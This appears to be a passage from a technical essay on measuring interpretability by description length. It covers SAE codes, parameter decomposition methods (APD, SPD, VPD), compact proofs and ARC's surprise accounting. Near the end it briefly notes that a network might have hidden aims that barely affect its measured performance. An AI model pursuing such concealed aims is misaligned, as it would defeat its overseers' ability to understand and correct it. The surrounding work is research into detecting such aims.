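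The constant $c$ doesn't grow with the data, so it becomes negligible for very long strings. But if two descriptions differ by less than $2c$ bits in one language, the other language may reverse their order. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that $c$ can be arbitrarily large, and *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any given sequence, some machine makes it as simple as possible.

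*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov as supposing that reasonable languages would give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. For Ramírez and Sapiro's photograph, the descriptions with 170 and 20 directions differed by a little over 20,000 bits, so a change of language could reverse their ranking if it shifted the estimates by tens of thousands of bits, but not if it shifted them by hundreds.

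The theorem is even less help with the codes that people use for SAEs, because these are not general-purpose languages. A code that records each latent separately cannot include an interpreter for a joint code, so no constant limits the difference in length between the two. When A and B each occur on 10% of inputs and together on 5%, recording them separately takes 0.09 bits more per input than recording them jointly. This difference grows with the number of inputs and reaches 90,000 bits over a million inputs.

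Practical codes also contain assumptions about what features are like. Separate records are efficient for independent latents, a tree for subtypes, and a block code for directions that switch on together. When an analyst uses one of these codes and finds features of the matching kind, the result may be partly due to the code.

Description length still depends on the choice of code when a method has no adjustable settings. Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle*, describe their algorithms as completely parameter-free. But they also list as an advantage that the analyst can build in prior information, such as Markov dependencies, in which each item depends on those next to it. Deciding what prior information to build in is a choice of code, even if it involves no number to tune.

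### Fixing the choices in advance

A defender of the criterion can reply that most measurements rest on conventions, and that researchers can agree on these before they see the results. Statisticians already make such a choice when they use some modern MDL codes, which require the user to choose a function somewhat like a prior in Bayesian statistics. Grünwald and Roos accept that this choice is often partly subjective, but argue that for many statistical models one choice is clearly preferable.

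Deshpande chose how much weight to give readout error by a rule he had written down in advance. The rule was to take the smallest weight that cut readout error by at least 10% while raising squared error by no more than 1%. He applied it to short training runs on separate data before training the three final pairs. Fixing the rule in advance prevents a researcher from picking the convention that gives the most attractive answer, but it can't show that the convention is the right one.

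Testing several conventions is more informative than testing one. Fel and colleagues found that blocks generally gave shorter codes than single directions at all four tolerances they tested, so this finding is fairly robust to the choice of tolerance, but the best block size is not. They did not vary the form of the code, so the result could still depend on it.

The same approach could work for dictionary size. An analyst could report every size that gives the shortest description under some reasonable combination of tolerance, precision and amount of data. A narrow range would be good evidence that the network has a characteristic granularity. In the invented GPT-2 example, varying only the amount of data produces a range whose largest size is four times its smallest.

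### Short but unreadable

Under any of these conventions, the shortest code may be unreadable. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude nonlinear decoders for this reason, which can make the code much longer. For GPT-2 small, a sender could transmit the input text and the network itself, and the receiver could then run the network to recover the activations. Over a billion tokens, this would take at most about 19.6 bits per token: 15.6 for the text and 4 for the network's roughly 124 million parameters at 32 bits each.

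This code reproduces the activations of every layer, essentially exactly, in less than 20 bits per token, while the SAE needs up to 1,405 bits for an approximate copy of one layer. But the shorter code doesn't help researchers understand the network, because its decoder is the network itself. Restricting the choice to readable codes therefore matters at least as much as counting bits.

There is very little evidence on whether shorter codes are easier to understand within that restriction. Anthropic found in 2023 that total information did not generally correlate with how interpretable its latents seemed. Apparently nobody has since compared bit counts with human or automated interpretability scores across a set of SAEs.

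Mencattini and colleagues ran the closest test, using L0 and squared error instead of bits. They took existing SAEs for a Gemma language model and their scores on nine measures from a public benchmark. They looked at pairs in which one SAE was no worse than the other on either active latents or error, and strictly better on at least one. In their theory, an SAE may have to mix concepts to be both sparse and accurate, so they expected the better SAE in each pair to look less interpretable.

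Automated interpretability, in which a language model judges the latents, gave the opposite order to the prediction in 89% of pairs of TopK SAEs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The measure that agreed best with the prediction tests how well a few latents predict known concepts, and it gave the opposite order in 35% of pairs. Mencattini and colleagues take this as a sign that automated interpretability is unreliable.

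That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem concerns the least mixed SAE possible within given limits on L0 and error, while the test compares SAEs that people happened to train. An SAE with more active latents and more error than another falls short of what its looser limits permit, and its latents may be worse as well. The 89% could then mean that sparser and more accurate SAEs really do have latents that are easier to label.

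Counting bits could change how some pairs of SAEs rank, because an SAE with fewer active latents may have a much wider dictionary. The SAEs and their scores are already public, so this comparison would not require training new SAEs.

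## Describing the network's parameters instead of its activations

A description of activations can be short because it exploits patterns in the text that the network never uses. Suppose one direction in a layer's activations shows whether a passage comes from a legal contract, but every later weight matrix maps that direction to zero, so changing the activation along it cannot change the output. An SAE trained on squared error will still learn a latent for contracts if the activations vary enough along that direction. The latent may shorten the code and have a clear label, even though it describes only the input text and not what the network does with it.

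One answer is to change what the SAE must preserve. In 2024, Dan Braun, Jordan Taylor, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Lee Sharkey proposed end-to-end SAEs, which learn from the network's output. The later layers run on the SAE's copy of the activation, and training penalizes any difference from the original output. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as using as few directions as possible to reconstruct the output and the hidden activations. The latent for contracts disappears because the network's output doesn't depend on it.

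This doesn't solve the problem of dictionary size, because a dictionary of memorized activations could still reproduce every output on the training texts. The latents also describe the results of a computation without breaking the weights that perform it into parts.

### Dividing up the weights

Braun and colleagues, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, decompose the weights themselves. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), puts all the network's weights into one long list of numbers, $\theta^*$. It then learns $C$ parameter components $P_1, \ldots, P_C$, each a list of the same length, with three aims:

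- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to $\theta^*$.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

For example, a network might use weights in several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue. Those weights would form one component, and removing it should change the output only on inputs where the network uses that fact.

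Treating the whole network as one component is faithful but not simple. Dividing it into single weights is also faithful and makes each component simple, but most inputs then need a great many components. The direction for legal contracts has no component because no later weights act on it.

The data still influence the result, because minimality is averaged over the training inputs. If the network always uses two mechanisms on the same inputs, the data give no reason to separate them.

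### The bits for a list of active components

Braun and colleagues derive their aims from a description length. For each input, a sender lists the active components and states how strongly each affects the output, which they call its attribution. The total is

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } \mathbf{x}} \Big( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l}) \Big),$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ in weight matrix $l$, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits for one attribution. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it acts on. A rank-one matrix measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another. If every component is a single rank-one matrix, the total is $L_0(\alpha + \log_2 C)$, the same form as the simple bound for an SAE. The formula leaves out the bits for sending the components themselves.

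One of the two terms favors a few large components, and the other favors many small ones. A large component needs only one label, but the sender must send bits for its full rank whenever any part of it is in use. Many small components avoid this, but each needs its own label.

Take two rank-one components, each active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and both active on a fraction $q$. Separately they take $2p(\alpha + \log_2 C)$ bits per input. A merged component has rank two and is active whenever either part is needed, so it takes $(2p - q)(2\alpha + \log_2 C)$. Merging gives the shorter description when

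$$\frac{q}{p} > \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + \log_2 C}.$$

The table applies this to a network with 1,024 components, where each of the two is active on 10% of inputs and both are active together on 5%.

| Bits per attribution ($\alpha$) | Separate | Merged | Overlap ($q/p$) at which merging starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 58% |
| 16 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 76% |

The network is the same in all three rows, but the analyst's choice of precision determines whether it has one mechanism here or two. Braun and colleagues say that $\alpha$ controls the resolution of the decomposition. At $\alpha = 0$, everything merges into the original network, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, every component becomes rank one.

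### Whether description length justifies simple components

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader questioned why the number of bits should depend on rank. An attribution is a single number for the whole component, so sending it should take $\alpha$ bits whatever the component's rank. Description length would then justify minimality but not simplicity, which would be an extra preference.

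One of the researchers replied that the formula assumes a separate attribution for each rank-one piece. The calculation does produce these attributions before adding them up, but the researcher conceded that the method doesn't require anyone to store or send them, and found this part of the argument unsatisfying. It wasn't clear what the receiver would want them for.

The objection matters because, without the rank term, the shortest description is the trivial one, in which the whole network is a single component that is always active and takes $\alpha$ bits. A receiver who has the weights and the input doesn't need even those bits to get the output, because they can run the network. The case for low rank therefore has to rest on what people can understand, much as the case for coding latents separately did.

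Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity. In the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey said the team was not fully happy with it, though he thought it was a fairly reasonable way to define using little machinery. One problem is that rank depends on how the network is laid out. If two networks do essentially the same computation, one within a single layer and the other across several, the second may count as more complex.

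### From bits to losses

Training cannot minimize the formula directly, because the number of active components and the rank both change in jumps. APD uses three smoother losses instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|\theta^* - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}.$$

The first term enforces faithfulness. Training for minimality takes four steps:

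1. Run the network on a batch of inputs and calculate how sensitive each output is to each weight.
2. Combine these sensitivities with the weights in each component to estimate how much the output depends on that component. This is its attribution.
3. Keep the components with the largest attributions, an average of $k$ per input.
4. Run the network again with only those components, and train them to reproduce the original output.

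The simplicity loss replaces the rank of each active component with a sum over its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. Each value is raised to a power $p$ below 1, so minimising the sum favours a few strong directions over many weak ones.

These losses correspond only loosely to the description length in bits. Training no longer minimizes the number of active components, because the analyst fixes $k$ and the loss measures how well that many components work. The $\log_2 C$ term is absorbed into $\beta$, which the analyst also sets. The attributions are first-order estimates, which can miss a component's influence where an attention head already attends almost entirely to one token. Halving a matrix lowers the simplicity loss without changing the matrix's rank, so this loss pushes training toward components that are too small.

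### Five inputs in two dimensions

The first test uses Elhage and colleagues' toy network, which compresses five inputs into two dimensions and rebuilds them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^\top \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each input is nonzero 5% of the time, and the five columns of $\mathbf{W}$ form a pentagon.

Braun and colleagues first work out what the mechanisms ought to be. They propose five matrices, each containing one column of $\mathbf{W}$ and zeros elsewhere. The matrices add up to $\mathbf{W}$, and each has rank one.

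They also satisfy minimality. Suppose only the first input is on, at strength 1. If the columns have length 1 and form a regular pentagon, the five values before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU leave only the first value above zero. With only the first column, the values before the bias are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the final output is the same, because the other four columns contributed only interference that the network filters out.

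APD found components that closely matched these five, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.998 between the columns of $\mathbf{W}$ and their best matches. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could not have found these components because it splits a rank-two matrix into only two pieces.

The matching columns were 11% too short on average, which Braun and colleagues tentatively attribute to a conflict between the simplicity and minimality losses. Training was also brittle, and they had to calculate attributions differently for this network. A larger version, with 40 inputs in ten dimensions, was easier to train and gave a similarity of 0.996.

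### More computations than neurons

The second toy network uses only 50 neurons to calculate $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of its 100 inputs, so every neuron contributes to several functions. APD started with 130 components, to allow for some that become inactive during training, and learned components for all 100 functions.

To check the components, Braun and colleagues removed half of them at random. The error rose a great deal when they removed components responsible for the active inputs, and hardly rose otherwise. However, for some functions, removing supposedly unrelated components caused errors, because those components also implemented part of a second function.

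The value of $k$ affected how the functions were divided among components. On average one input was active at a time, but Braun and colleagues set $k$ to 1.28 so that a batch would almost never have more active inputs than active components. At this value, some functions were spread over several components. With $k = 1$ this happened less, but more components carried out two functions in full.

The third network splits the 50 neurons between two layers, so a single function can involve both. APD again found components for individual functions, each with weights in both layers, but more of the components carried out two functions. Restricting every component to rank one in each layer largely removed both these double-function components and the spreading.

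In all three cases the researchers knew the answer in advance and adjusted the settings until APD found it. They describe the method as suitable only for toy models because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to those settings.

### Removing components in any combination

Braun and colleagues use a counterexample to show that faithfulness and a small number of active components aren't enough. Their decomposition includes a set of expert networks, each good at one task and unrelated to the weights of the network under study. It also includes one last component, equal to those weights minus the sum of the experts. All the components together sum to the network's weights, and on each task a single expert reproduces the output, but none of the components shows how the network works.

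To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues also require the output to stay the same no matter which inactive components are removed, wholly or in part. The counterexample fails this test because switching one unrelated expert back on would disrupt the output.

The condition also blocks feature splitting. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional activation unchanged. Two rank-one components are enough, one for each axis. An analyst who wanted fewer active components could add a third for the diagonal direction, and a fourth that cancels the third so that the sum stays correct. For an activation on the diagonal, the third component alone gives the right output. But switching the two axis components back on while the fourth stays off doubles the output, so the diagonal component fails the test. Nothing similar stops an SAE from adding a latent for the diagonal.

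APD relies on attributions instead of testing this condition. Its successor from later in 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), does test it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) explains how SPD works and builds on it.

SPD trains a second network to predict a number $g$ between 0 and 1 for each component on each input, its causal importance. A component with $g = 0$ should be removable, and one with $g = 1$ should not. In training, SPD multiplies each component by

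$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ random between 0 and 1},$$

and requires the output to stay close to the original. An important component therefore stays fully on, while an unimportant one takes any strength at random. A penalty on $g$ keeps the number of important components low, so the analyst no longer fixes $k$.

SPD also takes much less compute than APD. Each APD component has as many parameters as the whole network, whereas SPD learns rank-one pieces of single weight matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes only 3,840 numbers to store. A later step can group subcomponents from different matrices into full components.

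### A penalty derived from precision

Researchers applied SPD to toy models and to one layer of GPT-2 small, but not to a whole language model. Bushnaq and colleagues found two weaknesses when they tried to scale it up. Random strengths seldom produced the worst combination, and a deliberate search found combinations that made the output worse than random. A rank-one piece could also have two unrelated functions, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

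Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains against an opponent that looks for the most damaging strengths. It also penalizes pieces that are important too often. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the second change with an argument about bits. If a piece is important on $n$ tokens, any rounding error in its weights does harm $n$ times. To keep the total harm below a limit, its weights need about

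$$b = \frac{1}{m}\log_2 n + \text{constant}$$

bits each, where the harm on one token grows as the $m$-th power of the error. With $m = 2$, the precision grows by $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$, the same rate as in Ramírez and Sapiro's rule for rounding an image dictionary.

This precision adds to the penalty every time a piece is used, so the penalty for a piece used $n$ times grows roughly as $n \log_2 n$. Splitting a piece used 1,000 times into two used 500 times each lowers the total from 9,966 to 8,966, as Bushnaq and colleagues intended.

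If the sender transmits the dictionary only once, as in a two-part code, description length instead favors keeping one piece over splitting it in two. With $m = 2$, the precision term is 5.0 bits per weight for one piece and 9.0 in total for two. Description length therefore favors splitting only if the sender transmits a piece again each time it is used. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the form of the penalty largely by trial and error.

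### A four-layer language model

They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained themselves. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 weight matrices (the embeddings were not decomposed). About 10,000 remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were active on each token.

The faithfulness test ran the model with different sets of subcomponents and measured the loss, which is how badly the model predicts text. The last column shows what share of its original training the model itself had completed when it reached the same loss.

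| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| all | 2.72 | 82% |
| important ones on, the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The active subcomponents alone reproduce much of the model's behaviour but lose most of the improvement from later training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4, which replaced only one layer but reduced performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. They warn that the comparison assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently.

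The opponent reveals a larger weakness. After it had searched for damaging strengths for 20 steps, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. On the usual definition of divergence, a model that gave every token the same probability would score below 11, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces make the predictions much worse than uniform guessing.

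Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable. In a network with superposition, each inactive mechanism adds a little interference, which mostly cancels out. An opponent can keep the positive interference and remove the negative, making even a correct decomposition fail. They can't say how much robustness is enough, though they suspect much more is achievable than VPD has reached.

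### Comparison with methods that decompose activations

Transcoders are similar to SAEs but are trained to predict a layer's output from its input. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feedforward layers of their model, once with transcoders and once with VPD's subcomponents. VPD raised the loss less at the same number of active units, whichever of three ways they were counted. But the transcoders had been trained to reconstruct activations, while VPD had been trained to preserve the network's output. When both methods had the same objective, VPD no longer had a consistent advantage, though the transcoders tended to do well only on the objective they were trained for.

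In the interpretability test, a language model had to pick out the text example that did not belong with the others. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, and better than transcoders trained end to end. Training transcoders on the network's output therefore seems to have made their latents less coherent, which is a reason for caution about end-to-end SAEs too.

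VPD and transcoders differed most clearly in how they responded to dictionary size. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same across the four VPD runs, so the extra capacity went unused.

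Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to finding how many units a language model has without having that number set in advance. However, the four runs share the same kind of losses, and the weights on those losses still have to be chosen. Earlier SPD experiments produced spurious extra pieces when the penalty on importance was too strong, though Bushnaq and colleagues say that a change to the training method largely removes them. A constant number of pieces also doesn't prove that each run found the same ones.

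Some subcomponents correspond to computations that are hard to see in activations. An attention layer moves information between tokens through several parallel heads. In this model, two subcomponents in the second layer help several heads attend to recent tokens. They are active on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, so whether they are active depends very little on the text. Removing the first sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect.

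### How much is left of description length

Bushnaq and colleagues still present VPD as a search for short descriptions, but don't report a total number of bits. By APD's formula, with 7 bits per attribution, the 205 active subcomponents would take about 4,200 bits per token. The undivided network, with 24 matrices of rank up to 768, would take up to 129,000 bits. The shorter description also gives a worse loss (2.94 instead of 2.71), which the formula does not convert into bits.

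They do use description length explicitly when they group subcomponents into larger components. This grouping again depends on a setting, $\alpha$, which they did not tune carefully. They rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were usually interpretable. The grouping also considers only subcomponents that are active on the same token. A mechanism that compares two tokens may use one subcomponent on the first and another on the second, and the grouping would miss that connection.

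More broadly, Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of the parameters "merely a proxy" for the length of the computation, and say that no principled, general measure of the computation's length exists. A short list of weights isn't necessarily a short account of a computation, because two subcomponents may each be simple but interact in a complicated way when they feed into the same neurons.

### What counts as a feature

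Decomposing parameters changes what "feature" refers to. Sharkey told Filan that SAEs look for a short description of activations, while APD focuses more on the computations than on their results. Braun and colleagues describe parameter components as steps in the network's algorithm, and suggest defining features as properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms.

On this definition, "cat" is a feature if the network has a mechanism that it uses for cats, and "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism for that combination. People don't have to understand the property, and the definition doesn't refer to what a larger network would do. A mechanism that the network uses on nearly every token, such as attending to recent tokens, has hardly any corresponding feature.

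The definition might also explain why some latents seem to contain others, like the Albert Einstein latent that Leask and colleagues decomposed. Braun and colleagues conjecture that this latent points partly in a physics direction because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to activations along that direction. Neither they nor Bushnaq and colleagues report a test of this conjecture.

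Sharkey told Filan that he had not decided whether a network has one true set of mechanisms. In his view, someone who builds a toy network by hand has one explanation of it in mind, but another explanation with more components, or more complicated ones, would still be an explanation, just a worse one. He suggested that for a trained network, too, the explanation people prefer may be the shortest and simplest.

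## Judging an explanation by proof length or remaining surprise

Bushnaq and colleagues could measure the length of a network's parameters, but not of its computation. One way around this is to pick something the network does, such as answering almost every question correctly, and measure how compactly one can explain why. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure this by the length of a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* instead counts how surprising the behaviour remains, in bits, to someone who has the explanation. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on proofs.)

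### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues prove that a network's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number $b$. They first prove in general that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a number higher than the accuracy. They then run that calculation on one particular network to get $b$. The proof includes both the general argument and a record of the calculation. The record is much longer, so they use the number of arithmetic operations as the length of the proof.

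Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but this brute-force proof is very long. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work and is useless. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove a bound close to the true accuracy with far fewer operations than brute force.

As a test case, Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single attention head and no feedforward layers. It attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to into the output.

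There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Because attention takes a weighted average, the network is right on a sequence if it is right on every related sequence made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The proof therefore has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four. Attention also depends very little on the last number, so a shorter proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as a single worst case and check only pairs.

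| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Three numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Two numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Two at a time, with simplified attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the behaviour completely. For brute force, this is one number for each of the 64 possible answers on every input. The second proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening it by another factor of 16 lowers accuracy by 25 points.

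Some of that loss comes from how the proof combines its bounds. Suppose one quantity is 10 in case A and 0 in case B, while another is 0 in case A and 10 in case B. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums guarantees only that it is at least 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the part that varies between cases from one quantity to the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the third proof guarantees only 34.9%, at about the same length. A loose bound can therefore come from a crude proof as well as from a poor explanation.

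They also compared networks at a fixed proof length. Some of the proofs assume that attention scores vary along a single direction, which represents the size of a number. The bounds were tighter for networks that fit this assumption more closely. In the clearest case, how closely a network fit the assumption accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

### Small errors that add up

Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Simplifying the product to a single direction introduces only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became trivial.

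A proof has to rule out that worst case, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason why it doesn't happen. They call this problem "compounding structureless errors". Bushnaq and colleagues trained an opponent against their parameter components, and it exploited the same kind of worst case.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found the same gap in a feedforward layer. Their networks add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. The layer has 512 neurons, and each acts like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. The exact area has a simple formula, so a proof can bound the layer's error by checking the positions and widths of the rectangles, without running the layer on every input. In the main network, the proven upper bound on the error was 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency of the curve,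 while the actual error was 3 to 5%. Overlaps and gaps between the rectangles partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no computationally efficient way to prove by how much.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

Even a loose bound can help decide between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had proposed two algorithms for such networks. Wu and colleagues found a structure that neither algorithm included, a small set of vectors that the rearrangements permute among themselves. A proof based on this structure ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

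*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity that works for mechanistic explanations from any source, which would include a dictionary of latents. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) works out what such a proof would involve for a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents.

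The proof goes through the network layer by layer. If the reconstruction error at layer $l-1$ is at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, then the error at the next layer is at most

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l .$$

Here $K_l$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can magnify a difference, and $t_l$ is the gap between the layer's output on the reconstructed activation and the crosscoder's reconstruction at layer $l$. If every $K_l$ were 3, an early error could grow 81-fold over four layers.

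The proof bounds $t_l$ in a feedforward layer with little computation by attributing each neuron's behaviour to the latent that affects it most and counting the other latents' contributions as error. That error measures how much latents interact in the network's nonlinear layers, which they can do even when the decoder satisfies independent additivity.

In a language model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories, the strongest latent made up on average 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other contributions raised this to 60%, with almost no increase in reconstruction error. In the second layer, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron on each token preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The bounds are informative for single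 feedforward layers but still vacuous for the whole model.

### Assuming no structure by default

ARC concluded from the work of Gross and colleagues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because a proof has to account for every interaction between parts, even incidental ones. It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random immediately gives that estimate.

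What ARC calls a heuristic explanation uses the same kind of reasoning. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from the default estimate

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

which applies until someone points out a correlation between $X$ and $Y$. The estimate can be wrong, but unexplained errors no longer have to combine in the worst way. For the networks that find a maximum, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

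To compare heuristic explanations, ARC adds two numbers of bits, much as a two-part code does:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts how many things in the explanation had to work out by chance. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is if the explanation is right. These terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but the two terms are both in bits, so an analyst can add them.

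### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The inputs feed two halves with seven AND or OR gates each, and a final gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
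| nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so each of the 256 results carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs. Knowing that the final gate is an OR lowers the surprise to $\log_2(4/3) = 0.415$ bits per result, but specifying OR rather than AND takes one bit.

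The NOT gates in the two halves are also related. In the first layer, each gate input in one half has a NOT exactly when its counterpart in the other half doesn't. In every later layer, both have a NOT or neither does. There are 15 such pairs, so the pattern takes 15 bits. It makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance and raises the estimated probability of TRUE from 75% to 78.1%.

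Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. This takes seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. Together, the patterns make the bottom half the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and no surprise remains. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and deriving the rest from it, so no shorter explanation should exist, except by chance.

Ordinary model selection by MDL would give a different answer, because the shortest model of the 256 results is "always TRUE", which contains no gates. In surprise accounting, the circuit is given, and the goal is to explain why this particular circuit behaves as it does.

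### What would count as a feature

The measures used by Gross and colleagues and by ARC suggest a test for features, though neither defines a feature this way. A quantity inside the network would count as a feature if naming it shortened the proof of a given bound or lowered the total surprise. The set of vectors that Wu and colleagues found would pass, since without it they had no useful proof.

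The direction for the size of a number gives a less clear result. The proof with simplified attention scores uses this direction and leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained as the proof above it in the table. But it takes about twice as many operations, and its bound is slightly looser. Judged by proof length, using the direction this way gains nothing in so small a network, even though the network clearly attends by size. Proof length also leaves out the general argument, where a person would explain what the features are, so it hardly penalizes a long list of them.

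Total surprise includes the explanation, but it can't always be used to measure what each part of the explanation contributes. In the circuit, adding the pattern of NOT gates to the first explanation saves less than a tenth of a bit, while adding both patterns saves 84 bits. Whether the pattern of NOT gates seems worth naming depends on what else the analyst has noticed, so a search that adds one feature at a time could stop too early.

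The best explanation also depends on how much behaviour there is to explain, just as the best dictionary size depended on the number of tokens. If the circuit had only 50 possible inputs, the explanation that points out the OR gate would total 21.8 bits, less than the 23 bits of the complete explanation.

The number of bits needed for each part depends on what the analyst treats as random. In the example, each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR. If there were four equally likely types of gate, the final gate and the seven pairs would take two bits each, and the complete explanation would take 31 bits. In an online discussion, the researcher who devised the example called the choice somewhat arbitrary and said the problem it raises was unresolved.

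### Small networks and unreadable explanations

The networks that find a maximum have about 8,300 weights each, and the useful guarantees for whole networks cover only simple mathematical tasks. ARC has suggested training an explanation's free parameters to minimize total surprise, perhaps in a model of activations similar to an SAE. Apparently nobody has yet reported a total surprise for a language model.

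Reaching that point might not help people understand the network. A proof with two million operations is short only by comparison, and a person follows the general argument rather than the calculation. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, which describes its work in 2025, accepts that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate the network's average output. The goal is for this estimate to be at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs for the same computing time.

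An explanation could meet that goal just by stating the average. ARC therefore requires it to help answer randomly chosen questions about the network, which should favour quantities that are useful for more than one question. But someone still has to decide which behaviour matters. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* notes that a network might have hidden aims that barely affect its measured performance. An explanation would have to cover those aims without using bits to describe everything else that is irrelevant to performance.

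There is also no settled way to write down a network's structure. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, wrote in 2026 that the best current guess is some form of compression. One candidate is related to sophistication, which counts the bits that describe an object's regularities but not those that look random. He added that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.
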